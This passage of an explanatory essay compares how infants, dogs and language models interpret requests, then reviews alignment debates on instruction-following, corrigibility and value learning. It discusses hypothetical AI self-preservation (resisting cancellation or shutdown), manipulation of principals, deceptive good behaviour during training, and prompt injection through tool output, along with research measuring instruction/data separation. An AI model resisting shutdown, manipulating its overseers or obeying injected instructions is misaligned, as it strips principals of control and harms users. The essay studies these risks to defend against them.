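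Southgate and colleagues considered whether the infants were taking the experimenter's words literally. In the first two experiments she asked, "Do you remember what I put in here?", and the object she had put in the box she was pointing to was now in the other one. In the third experiment she asked, "Do you know what's in here?" instead, and 9 of 12 infants still chose the other box. The researchers also doubted that infants could have used the rule that a person who hasn't seen something will get it wrong, because it isn't obvious how that rule would lead them to the right object. With two boxes, though, an infant who expected a mistake would only have to choose the box the experimenter didn't point to.

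The new wording doesn't rule out another explanation. The infant may remember which object the experimenter last saw in each box and bring her that object when she points to the box, without representing her as believing anything. When she watches the swap, the infant updates this memory, which would also produce the result in the comparison condition. Whether such a record counts as a simple form of theory of mind is partly a dispute about definitions. In this experiment, it would let the infant fetch the right object just as well as attributing a belief would.

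### Do infants really allow for false beliefs?

At first the result agreed with other research. By the mid-2010s, more than 25 reports had described signs of false-belief understanding in children younger than four. Many of these reports relied on where infants looked and for how long. Later attempts to repeat the best-known experiments often failed.

Results from the fetching task are mixed. In *Retrospective attribution of false beliefs in 3-year-old children* (2018), Király and colleagues found evidence that 18-month-olds took a speaker's false belief into account when they could track it as events unfolded. But when the infants learned only afterward that the speaker's sunglasses had been opaque, so she couldn't have seen the objects move, they didn't revise their interpretation of her request, though three-year-olds did.

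In *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues tried to repeat the original experiment more closely. Two laboratories tested 17-month-olds with the original procedure and compared them with three-year-olds. They also gave a modified version to two-year-olds and a verbal one to older children and adults. They didn't reproduce the original result, and only the adults showed evidence of taking the false belief into account.

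The task failed to detect false-belief understanding even in older children who have it, so these results don't show that infants lack it. The results suggest that the task is a poor test. A request from an adult who is pointing to the wrong box may be confusing for reasons unrelated to her beliefs.

Related work has had the same problem. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked toward where a person with a false belief would search. Southgate and Csibra later co-authored *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis et al., 2021), which tested 160 toddlers. Only about half looked in the expected direction even when the person's belief was true, so the method couldn't show whether the toddlers understood false beliefs.

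The result of 28 infants out of 36 is therefore too uncertain to support the claim that people need theory of mind from the start in order to follow requests. The failed replications don't establish the opposite claim either. Allowing for a false belief is also demanding, and an infant who fails to do it could still understand that her mother wants the cup. That simpler understanding may be all that most requests require.

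### Whose requests count

*Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann et al., 2021) tested whether dogs are sensitive to intentions of this more modest kind. An experimenter passed food to 51 dogs through a gap in a transparent partition. She then deliberately pulled a piece back, seemed to drop it, or couldn't pass it because the gap was blocked. Each time, the food ended up on her side, and the dog could walk around the partition to get it. Dogs waited longer before doing so when she had pulled the food back on purpose.

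A dog that understood the experimenter's intention would have reason to hesitate, because she had shown that she didn't want it to have the food. But pulling food away also looks different from dropping it, and pet dogs have plenty of chances to learn that people scold them for taking food that was pulled away but not food that was dropped. The design weakens simpler explanations, since the dog fails to get the food in every condition, but it doesn't rule out this one. The experimenter also didn't ask the dogs to do anything. At most, the result shows that dogs have some of the sensitivity that a hearer could use to interpret a request.

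It also doesn't test whether dogs distinguish people who may forbid them the food from people who may not. None of these experiments varies the speaker's right to make the request. The speakers are parents, therapists, trainers and experimenters running a game, and the hearer has no reason to question that right. In the Potato Head experiment a second adult also speaks, but she doesn't ask for anything.

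Authority is particularly hard to study by measuring compliance, because a child who understands a request and rejects it looks the same as a child who hasn't understood. Kissine and colleagues suggest that some of the seven younger children who left the toy without a hat may have been unwilling to let an adult interfere with their play. If so, those children noticed the request and interpreted it correctly, but scored zero because they judged that they didn't have to obey.

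A proper test would need speakers who use the same words and want the same thing but differ in whether they are entitled to ask. It would also need to separate entitlement from habit, for example by giving a newcomer whom nobody has obeyed before the right to decide. A hearer who had learned only which speakers' requests usually lead to rewards would ignore the newcomer, while one who understood who had the right to decide would obey.

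## What language models use to pick out and interpret an instruction

Unlike the experimenters who studied children and dogs, developers of AI assistants routinely vary the speaker's right to give instructions. They specify in writing who has this right and assign it through labels on the text, so a new user has a user's full authority from the first message.

### Labels on the text

Before a model processes a conversation, software joins the labeled messages into a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers showing where each message begins and whose it is. A model that has only learned to continue text has not learned what these markers mean. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company trains its models further on conversations in this format, in which they play only the assistant. From this training, a model can learn that text marked as a user's usually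 calls for a response and that text marked as a tool's is usually material to work with.

So far this resembles the crane operator's flags, since one can learn to respond to a marker without thinking about the person behind it. But the labels don't always show who wrote a message, because a developer can send the model messages marked as the assistant's own that the assistant never wrote. OpenAI gives assistant messages no authority, so a line such as "Next I will delete the old reports" in the assistant's earlier output doesn't instruct the model to delete anything. Models also don't rely on the labels alone. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports, based on models' internal states, that they infer who is speaking partly from how a text reads.

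### Whose instructions count, according to the developers

Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless someone delegates it. Two revisions in the fall of 2025 made applying this rule depend more on judgment. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September revision clarified how models should handle "implicitly quoted" instructions. An email pasted into a message without quotation marks would be a natural example. The October revision let models treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

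Suppose a user asks an assistant to get a program running, and the program prints the error "Install the missing library first." Nobody has told the assistant to obey error messages, but it may follow this one because the user wants the program to run. It should not follow a command in the same output to mail the user's files somewhere. Both lines have the same label, so to treat them differently, the assistant has to consider what the user is trying to do.

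The September revision also compared the assistant to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The user and the assistant must agree, explicitly or implicitly, on which actions, subgoals and costs are acceptable. This resembles the agency-law rule that an agent may do what the principal's objectives reasonably require, and it raises the same question of how to know what someone has implicitly agreed to.

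*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. It treats instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but act on what its principals want. The constitution generally relies less on fixed rules than OpenAI's text does. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rules Anthropic might have written, and to act well in situations that Anthropic would have failed to anticipate in those rules.

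Under either policy, an email can affect what the assistant should do because of something a principal wants. The assistant can identify its principals from the roles, but it may need to judge a principal's intentions to work out how far that principal has authorized it to follow instructions in other text.

### Measuring the separation of instructions from data

Written rules describe what developers want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Zverev and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two kinds of text apart. They treat a model *g* as taking an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They then add a short extra instruction *x*, called a probe, either to the data or to the instruction, and compare the results:

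`separation(g) = average of D( g(s, d + x), g(s + x, d) )`

*D* measures how different the model's two distributions of possible outputs are. A model that doesn't distinguish instructions from data will respond in much the same way wherever the probe is, so its score will be low. One that does will carry out the probe when it is in the instructions but only process it as text when it is in the data.

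In practice, the researchers used probes whose answers are easy to detect. For example, a request to summarize an article might come with the probe "Say in what year the French Revolution began." If "1789" appears in the output, the model has probably answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes the model doesn't answer when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are in the instruction. If a model answers 90 of 100 probes in the instruction, and still answers 27 of those 90 when they are in the data, its score is 63/90, or 70 percent. If the score counted all probes, a model could do well by not following instructions at all.

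None of the models in the study separated instructions from data well. Rewording the prompts and training the models further either helped little or made them less useful. Zverev and other researchers later proposed ASIDE, a change to the models themselves that rotates the numerical code for every token of data. The word "delete" then has a different code in an article than in an instruction, so the model no longer has to rely on distant markers to distinguish the two. ASIDE improved separation without making the models less capable.

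This measure depends on where an instruction appears, so it would suit a conventionalist. It doesn't test whether a model can tell when a user has authorized it to follow some of the instructions in the data. A model that never acted on anything in a document would get a perfect score, but it would fail a user who says "do whatever the manager's email asks."

### Commands and descriptions

The standing directions in a system message have enough authority that they hardly need to be phrased as commands. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) examined how much the wording matters, using the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. He divided the prompt into 56 blocks and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate it from English into Mandarin, French and Spanish. He then tested how well four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Medium 3.1)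 followed 22 of the blocks. The user's messages were always in English.

The prompt's language affected the models differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, Haiku scored 0.85 for following the English prompt and 0.74 for the Spanish one, while Mistral scored 0.73 and 0.79. When Mason removed blocks from the prompt one at a time, every removal in English made Haiku follow the prompt less well overall, but most removals in Spanish made it follow the prompt better, as though the instructions had been interfering with each other.

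He then rewrote some of the commands as descriptions. One block told the model not to use certain tools while saving changes to a program. When he replaced this command with a list that marked those tools "Disabled," the variation in scores between languages fell by 81 percent, and Haiku went from never following the Mandarin version to always following it. In the Spanish prompt, he turned three blocks of commands into statements such as "Status: available." Before this change, removing pairs of blocks had raised Haiku's scores very slightly on average, but afterward it lowered them. Some of the blocks he hadn't rewritten also stopped interfering.

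Mason concludes that models treat instructions as social acts. He thinks they have learned from their training texts that the force of an imperative varies between communities, while describing something involves no claim to authority and so can't create competition for it.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that wording matters. The rewrite of the block about tools replaced a chain of conditions with a plain list, so it may have helped because the list was easier to follow. No native speakers checked the translations. Mason tested the Spanish rewrite only on Haiku, and the average effect of removing blocks from the original Spanish prompt was close to zero.

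Haiku treated "Disabled" as a reason not to use a tool, although the word doesn't tell anyone to do anything. The children who added a hat on hearing "He has no hat!" likewise treated a description as a reason to act. Haiku may have learned that anything a system message says about a tool limits what Haiku should do, or it may have inferred what someone who writes that a tool is disabled would want. Mason's experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

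### A speaker who leaves things out

An instruction may be incomplete even when an assistant has noticed it and the speaker is entitled to give it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model acting on a user's behalf should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects. Knowing how the particular speaker talks helps the model do this well.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a building game called Build What I Mean. A speaker describes a structure of colored blocks, and a model builds it by giving coordinates. Some instructions omit a color or a number. If the speaker says "Stack three blue blocks" and then "Stack two blocks to the left," a builder will normally assume the second stack is also blue.

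Each of two speakers gives 20 instructions per session, of which eight are complete and 12 omit a color or a number. Pragmatic Pia omits a detail only when this usual assumption gives the right answer. Literal Lisa can be trusted for what she explicitly says, but the usual assumption gives the right answer for only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the builder learns the correct structure, so it can work out how reliable each speaker is.

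In the first experiment, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each played 30 sessions and rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. With complete instructions, they built more than 95 percent of the structures correctly and were almost fully confident, whoever was speaking. With Pia's incomplete instructions, GPT made the usual assumption 98 percent of the time, Claude 92 percent and Gemini 89 percent. When Lisa's structures departed from that assumption, GPT's rate fell to 79 percent and Gemini's to 70 percent, but Claude's stayed at 92 percent. All three were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, though Claude's ratings differed by only about 0.1 points.

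The second experiment replaced the ratings with a chance to ask a question. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. The builder could ask one question per instruction, losing 5 points each time, and would get a brief, correct answer.

These point values determine when the builder should ask. A builder who asks and then builds correctly earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. A builder who guesses and has probability *p* of being right earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points on average, so guessing is better only if *p* is above 0.75. For Pia's incomplete instructions, the usual assumption is always right, so the builder should never ask. For Lisa's, it is right one time in three, and relying on it loses 3.3 points on average, so the builder should always ask.

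| Model | Loss of confidence with Lisa (first experiment) | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.3 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to the best strategy. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had fallen most with Lisa, never asked her anything. Gemini asked both speakers about almost every omission, even though it could have inferred many of Pia's answers. Claude asked Lisa only slightly more often than Pia.

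A builder who knew both speakers' habits and made no mistakes would score 340 points in a session. One who asked about every omission would score 280, and one who never asked and always made the usual assumption would score 240. Based on the published averages, Claude scored about 225 points per session, GPT 184 and Gemini 166. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT but scored lower because it lost so many points by asking questions. Gemini must also have made some ordinary building errors, since it asked about nearly everything that was missing.

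Bila and colleagues compare these results with those of people who played an earlier version of the game. Forty people, half of the sample, asked at least one question. They asked on 37.1 percent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 percent of Pia's. These people received no answers and didn't lose points for asking, so they had less reason than the models to ask Lisa or to avoid asking Pia. These differences make the comparison loose, but the people clearly adjusted to the speaker.

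Bila and colleagues describe the models' results as a gap between judgment and action. But the ratings and the questions came from separate sessions, so the models may have paid less attention to who was speaking when they weren't regularly rating their confidence. The totals in the second experiment imply that each model played only four sessions, which is too few to tell whether Claude's extra question to Lisa was more than chance. The models also date from late 2025, and later ones may do better. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026.

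At the end of the first experiment, the researchers asked the models to compare the two speakers. Every model answered that Pia was easier to follow because Lisa left out more information, but both speakers left out the same amount. Their answers correctly identified which speaker caused more errors, but not what she did differently.

### Combining what people say with what they do

A builder in that game has only the speaker's words and past record, but an assistant can often also see what the person is doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes a program that uses both the person's words and their actions. It relies on inverse planning, which works backward from a person's actions to the goals that would have made them sensible. For each goal the person might have, the program computes a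 joint plan for achieving it and estimates how likely the person would be to act and speak as they did under that plan. A language model supplies the estimates for the words.

Suppose that Mia is trying to reach one of three gems behind locked doors, each of which needs a key of its own color. Gem A is on the right behind a red door. Gem B is on the left behind a red door and then a yellow one. Gem C is on the left behind a yellow door. At first the assistant considers the three equally likely. Mia walks left and says, "Can you get the red key?" With some made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

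| Gem | Chance of walking left | Chance of asking for the red key | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (red door) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 18% |
| B (red and yellow doors) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 73% |
| C (yellow door) | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 9% |

The products add up to 0.44, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the last column. The assistant would have favored gem A, at 64 percent, if it had considered only Mia's words, and it couldn't have chosen between B and C if it had considered only her walking, but the two together make B the most likely. There is also an 82 percent chance that Mia needs the yellow key, so the assistant should bring that too, although she didn't mention it.

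This program is designed to attribute goals to people, which is what the intentionalist says a hearer must do. It also needs a list of possible goals, and that list depends on its world model. Like Cohen and Levesque's derivation, it does not account for authority, so it would help a burglar as readily as anyone else.

In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) gave language models similar problems without building in any of this machinery. They adapted 16 of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' grids into 20 scenarios, of which eight had clear instructions, six incomplete and six ambiguous. In each, a simulated person moves and then says something like "Can you get the red key?" The model has to identify the gem the person wants and plan how to help. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B with two kinds of prompt, and also had 52 students each attempt ten of the scenarios.

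The first prompt contained the rules and two worked problems, almost the same information the students had. With this prompt, GPT-4o identified the right goal in 50 percent of the scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 in 60 percent and Gemma in 5 percent. The students averaged 80 percent. The second prompt contained seven examples of step-by-step reasoning and an instruction to infer from the person's movements and words which gem they wanted. GPT-4o's score then rose to 85 percent, DeepSeek-R1's to 80 percent and Gemma's to 30 percent.

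Saad and colleagues emphasize that the better models matched the students, but only with more help than the students had. With 20 scenarios, the difference between 80 and 85 percent is a single scenario. The result still helps show where the difficulty lay, because the extra examples didn't tell the models which gem the person wanted in a new grid. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could work that out when shown how, but were less likely to do so otherwise.

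The students also had difficulty, and only 56 percent of those who tried the hardest scenario identified the person's goal. In that scenario, the person asks for "the red key" when there are two, one of them locked behind a blue door, and walks toward a blue key. The best plan is to fetch the red key within reach while the person collects the blue one.

### What a question is for

In these games, the assistant can be sure that the person wants help, but ordinary speakers sometimes leave even that unclear. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested whether models could tell what people meant by the same question in different situations. If a timid guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting beside an open window, the guest probably wants the host to close it. In other situations, the same words could be an offer to turn on the heating or a plain question.

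Twelve models chose among five interpretations for each of 400 difficult cases. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 67 percent correct, and the smallest model, GPT-5-Nano, got 45 percent. People averaged 88 percent. Arai and Ren chose these cases partly because models and people had disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday conversation.

Some of the mistakes came from reading too much into the situation. In one case, a parent had ignored a child's request for louder music and then, looking sheepish, asked, "Could you please turn down the volume?" Human judges took this as a request to turn down the music, but a model took it as an apology for ignoring the child's taste in music. A model that had followed the most familiar use of "Could you please…" would have got it right. Considering the speaker's state of mind helps only if the hearer weighs the evidence for it correctly.

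### An intention, or something that goes with it

A model that interprets an instruction correctly may represent what the speaker wants, or it may track cues that usually accompany that desire. The building game can't show which, because a model could adjust to Lisa just by tallying how often the usual assumption fails when her name is on the instruction. The crane operator could do the same with two sets of urns, one for each spotter. The models described Lisa's habits incorrectly, which suggests that they had something like a tally, but this is weak evidence because people are also often wrong about why they find somebody hard to follow.

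In the gem scenarios, the model has to combine the direction of travel, the layout of the doors and the words to infer where the person is going, which takes more than counting. If the model would also change that conclusion when the person turned around, and use it to predict the person's next move, it is hard to see what more it would need to represent the person's goal, and a functionalist would require nothing more. But the scenarios don't require the model to represent beliefs, since the simulated people aren't wrong about where things are and don't ask for anything impossible.

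Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, varied what two characters believed and had a language model choose the listener's action from four options. In one set of simulations, the speaker says "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know it's broken, the sentence is probably a request. If both characters know, and each knows that the other knows, it is probably a real question about whether the window will still open. In 200 simulations of this kind, the model often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. Lombardi and Lenci suggest that its successes on earlier tests came from shallow associations between words.

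The test was run in November 2024 on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so the result is weak evidence of what today's models can do. A model may also fail such a test despite correctly inferring what the speaker believes, because it then chooses the wrong action. And some correct responses don't require thinking about the speaker. For example, when only the listener knows that the window's handle is broken, the right response is to say that the window won't open, and the listener's own knowledge is enough to suggest this.

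Researchers often test whether a model relies on shallow cues by making a trivial change to a problem and checking whether the model still gets it right. Saad and colleagues report that Ullman found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 struggled with false-belief stories after minor changes. They also report that Strachan and colleagues found that people failed altered stories too. Failing after a small change therefore doesn't by itself show that a person or model has no concept of other people's beliefs.

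Researchers can also examine a model's internal states directly. Saad and colleagues describe a study in which Jamali and colleagues found units inside language models, comparable to neurons, that responded to stories about true and false beliefs. The models therefore carry information related to what a character believes, but they may not use it, since a unit could respond to something that usually occurs in false-belief stories, such as an object moving while its owner is away.

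To find out whether a model uses an internal state that seems to represent someone's belief, researchers would have to change that state and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. The experiment most relevant to instructions would change a state that seems to represent a belief of the user's. Suppose a user tells an assistant to delete some reports, and the assistant has a state that seems to represent the user's mistaken belief that last night's backup succeeded. The assistant asks before deleting anything. If altering only that state made it delete the reports without asking, while its information about the disk stayed the same, there would be good reason to think it had been relying on attributing that belief to the user. The units that Jamali and colleagues found responded to characters in stories, which leaves open whether models use the same states when a real user gives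 them an instruction.

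## The case that following instructions is a sturdier aim than human values

Researchers who want AI systems to follow instructions mostly accept that a system has to work out what its principal means. They can grant step 1 of the argument about AI, and much of step 2, and still hold that following instructions is a sturdier aim than full human values. Some think it gives the system less to learn. Others think that small errors in learning it will do less damage than small errors in learning human values.

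### Learning what people mean by what they say

In 2024 Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in neuroscience, distinguished between a system that learns what a person wants and tries to provide it, and one that learns only what the person tends to mean by what they say, and does that. If an assistant of the first kind can tell that its user is fed up with a cluttered folder, it might clear the folder without being asked. Herd's system would wait for an instruction and use what it knew about the user to interpret it.

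The system would learn what people mean much as language models already do, by predicting text. Designers would then have to connect its motivation to that understanding. Herd estimated that the models of the time understood what people meant in more than 90 percent of cases, and thought this might be enough if the people in charge diligently asked questions and corrected mistakes.

Because errors remain, the system also needs a check, and Herd calls the whole aim "do what I mean and check." Before doing anything important, the system tells its principal how it understands the instruction and what it plans to do. This works only if the system is truthful. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), which defends a similar aim, therefore calls for AIs that follow the words and intent of instructions and report faithfully on their actions and observations.

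Herd compares the system to a good employee. When she is asked to prepare some reports for the first time, she says which reports she will prepare, where she will get the information and when she will finish. If she is told to increase sales of one product, she doesn't do it by taking customers from another of the company's products. Even if she is sure that her boss deeply wants a vacation, she won't arrange a month's cover without asking, because he would probably dislike having that decision made for him. A system that served the boss's values could reach the same conclusion, but it would have to correctly weigh his wish for a rest against his wish to run his own life, while the employee only has to ask.

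For the same reason, nobody has to decide what the far future should look like before switching the system on. In a comment on *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, Herd agreed that aligning an AI with a person's long-term intentions makes little sense, because people don't have many. He limits the aim to short-term intentions, meaning instructions as the speaker intended them. This target is clearer, but it gives the system less guidance when an instruction mentions "old" drafts and the user has never considered whether last month's count.

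The check also requires the system to know when to ask, and the models in Bila and colleagues' building game judged this badly. Newer models may do better, but designers would have to give the system a good employee's sense of when to consult her boss.

### When the last order is the only one that counts

In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) thinks following instructions is a harder aim than he first supposed. One reason is that current training rewards a model for carrying out the last instruction it received. A capable system whose top priority is fetching coffee has a reason to stop anyone from canceling the order. "Stop" is also an instruction, but such a system might try to keep its principal from giving it.

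Herd's first remedy is to make the system care most about following the *next* instruction. But a system that has shut down can't follow any more instructions, so now it has a reason to resist being switched off. He therefore suggests a ranked list of standing orders:

1. Shut down if told to.
2. Remain open to further instructions.
3. Carry out the latest instruction.

He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack, though he points out that language models can already handle several ranked goals fairly well.

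Some of his other worries would remain even if the ranking worked. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. A system with memory could think about how these aims fit together, store its conclusions, and end up with goals that nobody predicted. A system that follows instructions perfectly will also follow foolish and malicious ones.

Herd still judges instruction-following "probably easier" than full value alignment, and hopes that people could use an instruction-following AI to help solve the harder problem. Several of the difficulties, such as the unpredictable effects of memory, would also affect a system trained to serve human values, so they make both aims less likely to succeed but do little to change which is easier.

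### A concept that is slightly wrong

Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that aiming for AIs to follow instructions leaves more room for error than aiming for them to have human values. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who contend in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training leaves AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives. In their view, a superintelligent AI with such drives would take over and create a world that people would find worthless.

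Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI would bring about such a world if it pursued even slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough. This would rule out what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one with values so right that people could let it shape the whole future without correcting it. But Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should be trying to build one. He notes that even an AI with perfect values would probably take control, since that would help it promote them.

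He would rather have an AI that checks whether each action open to it follows the instructions, and rejects any that doesn't. It does this even when obeying now means obeying less later, as when someone tells it to shut down. It may still pursue a distant goal if told to, but only because that is how it follows the instruction. An AI built this way would have no goal of its own to get the coffee, and so no reason to stop the user from canceling the order.

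Carlsmith compares this AI's task of rejecting forbidden actions to picking out pictures of cats. Image-recognition programs don't see cats quite as people do, and a doctored picture can fool a program without fooling a person, but the programs still recognize cats in most new photographs. He suspects that making the most catlike image possible would require a much more accurate concept of a cat than recognizing one does, because the search for an extreme would exploit any difference between the program's concept and ours.

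He makes the same point with two AIs. The first cares about honesty, which keeps it from lying to gain power. The second cares about "schmonesty," which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. Carlsmith argues that the second AI can also be safe if schmonesty forbids the same lies in the dangerous situations the AI meets, or if the AI's behavior where the concepts differ is merely odd and not a grab for power. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little, but they still manage to trust one another in unfamiliar situations.

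This argument is stronger if the assistant picks at random from the methods it judges acceptable than if it picks the fastest. Suppose an assistant can think of 1,000 ways to empty a folder, of which its user would accept 900. It misjudges 1 percent of the acceptable methods and 1 percent of the others, so it approves 891 acceptable methods and one unacceptable one. If it picks at random from the methods it approved, it will choose the bad one about once in 900 tries. If it picks the fastest, and the bad one is fastest because it wipes the whole disk, it will choose the bad one every time.

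Carlsmith thinks his approach has two biggest problems. One is what alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbor, in which an AI pushing hard toward a goal finds whatever harmful route its prohibitions fail to cover. The other is giving the prohibitions the right weight. If they are too weak, the AI will override them when enough is at stake, and if they are absolute, it may be so cautious about breaking one that it is useless.

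### The replies Carlsmith expects

Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that good behavior so far is poor evidence, because a superintelligent AI would have many more options and would constantly face situations unlike those in its training. Carlsmith calls this plausible but not inevitable. He suggests that developers could increase an AI's abilities only in settings where it has no chance to go rogue, then test and retrain it at that level of ability before giving it more freedom.

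Carlsmith also considers a general complaint about machine learning, that too many different rules fit any limited set of training examples. The assistant that had only ever deleted files when there was a backup illustrates the problem. He answers that the complaint proves too much, since it would apply equally to recognizing cats, which trained systems usually do correctly with new examples.

Some theorists also object that an agent which doesn't consistently maximize one set of preferences can be exploited. It might pay a little for each of a series of trades and end up with what it had at the start. On this view, powerful AIs will eventually stop following rules about individual actions. Carlsmith replies that a rule-following agent can have consistent preferences at each moment, even if they change over time. Even if such an agent does lose something by following rules, the loss may be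 too small to matter much.

He also concedes that his argument gives no reason to worry less about an AI that behaves well in training only to win its makers' trust, and that strange concepts make an AI's behavior harder to predict. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which have fewer ways to escape control. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives.

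One of Carlsmith's concessions bears directly on step 3. An AI might learn a concept of lying tied to a picture of the world like Newtonian mechanics, and later adopt one more like quantum mechanics. Its concept of lying might then no longer apply to the world in the same way, and a prohibition based on that concept could allow new kinds of actions. He lists this as a possible form of the unblocked-neighbor problem and proposes no specific solution.

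Carlsmith suggests that the failure might be mild. If an AI plans only because instructions tell it to, damage to its concept of an instruction could also weaken its planning, leaving it less useful rather than dangerous. That seems right if the concept fails all at once. But an assistant that no longer understood "stop" while still understanding "clear out the folder" would be in a worse state than one that understood neither.

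### Keeping the principal able to correct the system

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that his AI's planning and prohibitions work against each other, and preferred an AI that plans to keep the principal in control. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes this approach. It centers on corrigibility, which roughly means keeping the principal able to correct the system. In *0. CAST*, the introduction to a series of essays, Harms (2024) argues that corrigibility is a single, fairly simple and universal concept that gives rise to obedience, caution, openness, low impact and a willingness to accept shutdown or modification.

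A corrigible system differs from one that only obeys the last order when no order covers the case. Suppose the user tells the assistant to clear out the old reports and goes to lunch. A system that aims only to carry out that order will delete them and has no reason to make the deletion easy to undo. A corrigible one would keep a record of what it removed, point out anything that looked like a mistake, and stop at once if the user came back and told it to. It obeys because it aims to keep the user in control, which requires that the user's orders have an effect.

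Harms wants corrigibility to be the system's only basic goal, with everything else it does serving that goal. An AI that also wanted to make the world good would have a reason to resist a correction it thought would make the world worse. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, apply the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's assistants. They argue that existing methods struggle with the complexity of specifying values and fail to deal with power-seeking.

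Harms also claimed that corrigibility is nearly unique among useful goals because an AI that has it doesn't try to protect it from change. An AI that wants to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, but an almost corrigible AI should help its makers correct its flaws. If so, designers could start with a rough version of corrigibility and improve it. That would be an advantage over human values, because an AI with a rough version of those might defend its mistakes.

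Harms has since reported that his attempt at a mathematical measure of corrigibility "failed catastrophically." In a 2025 follow-up, he also became more doubtful that rough versions tend to improve and that the proposal could succeed without better theory. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms that year, said there had been almost no experimental work on the idea. Herd thinks corrigibility is probably the better target, because it avoids both the coffee problem and the confusion of mixed goals, but he doubts that developers will adopt it.

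Critics also worry about manipulation. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* argues that a system must model its principal well to follow instructions, and that the same model would help it influence which instructions the principal gives. Harms himself considers manipulation the hard part of the problem. To avoid it, a system needs to distinguish informing someone from manipulating them, and that distinction isn't obviously any simpler than the concepts in human values.

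### Do values come back in through interpretation?

A commenter on Herd's 2025 post objected that "do what the principal says" has to mean "do what the principal's values imply they mean." A system that perfectly understood those values and acted on them would behave just as if it held them. On this view, aiming for instruction-following only hides the problem of learning values, because every wish depends on others that the speaker leaves unstated.

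Another commenter agreed that value learning returns, but denied that perfect understanding would settle what to do, because a person's values can be described in more than one way. For example, if someone keeps trying to quit smoking and failing, her behavior fits two descriptions. She may not really want to smoke, so that each cigarette is a mistake, or she may want to smoke, and her attempts to quit are either the mistake or something she does for other people's benefit.

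Such readings also differ in how much initiative they call for. A system told to fetch coffee could bring a cup. With as much initiative as possible, it could instead rearrange the principal's life so that he slept better and no longer wanted coffee. The second might serve him better, but it would be strange to call it following the instruction. So an instruction both gives evidence about someone's values and limits what the system may do about them. A system that merely shared the principal's values would have no such limit.

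Herd answers the objection by arguing that mistakes are easier to repair. Perfect interpretation would require perfect knowledge of the principal's values, but the principal can explain further and the system can ask. The researcher Nina Panickssery, among others, replies that interpreting an instruction sensibly takes common sense about people, which is different from sharing their values. Machines acquired most of their common sense by learning from examples, although people once thought they never would because nobody could define a book or a tree. Panickssery expects machines to learn what people mean by their requests in the same way.

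This answers part of the objection. A waiter who dislikes coffee can still bring a customer the right coffee, and a system can likewise use facts about what people value without caring about those things itself. But it has to represent those facts, and step 3 concerns whether such representations survive a change of world model. Common sense learned from examples could fail in that change along with everything else.

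Much then depends on how many of those facts an instruction involves. To fetch coffee, a system needs to know how the user takes it and perhaps how much it may spend, but it doesn't need a view about justice. Other people's interests can add to what the system must know, as another commenter on Herd's post argued, because a system that must refuse harmful requests has to weigh the harm, which requires an understanding of human values. Larger tasks can also require more knowledge. To interpret an instruction to run a company for ten years, a system would need to know so much about what the owner and everyone affected care about that it would already need most of the knowledge the rival aim requires.

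## The case that attributed intentions are as fragile as human values

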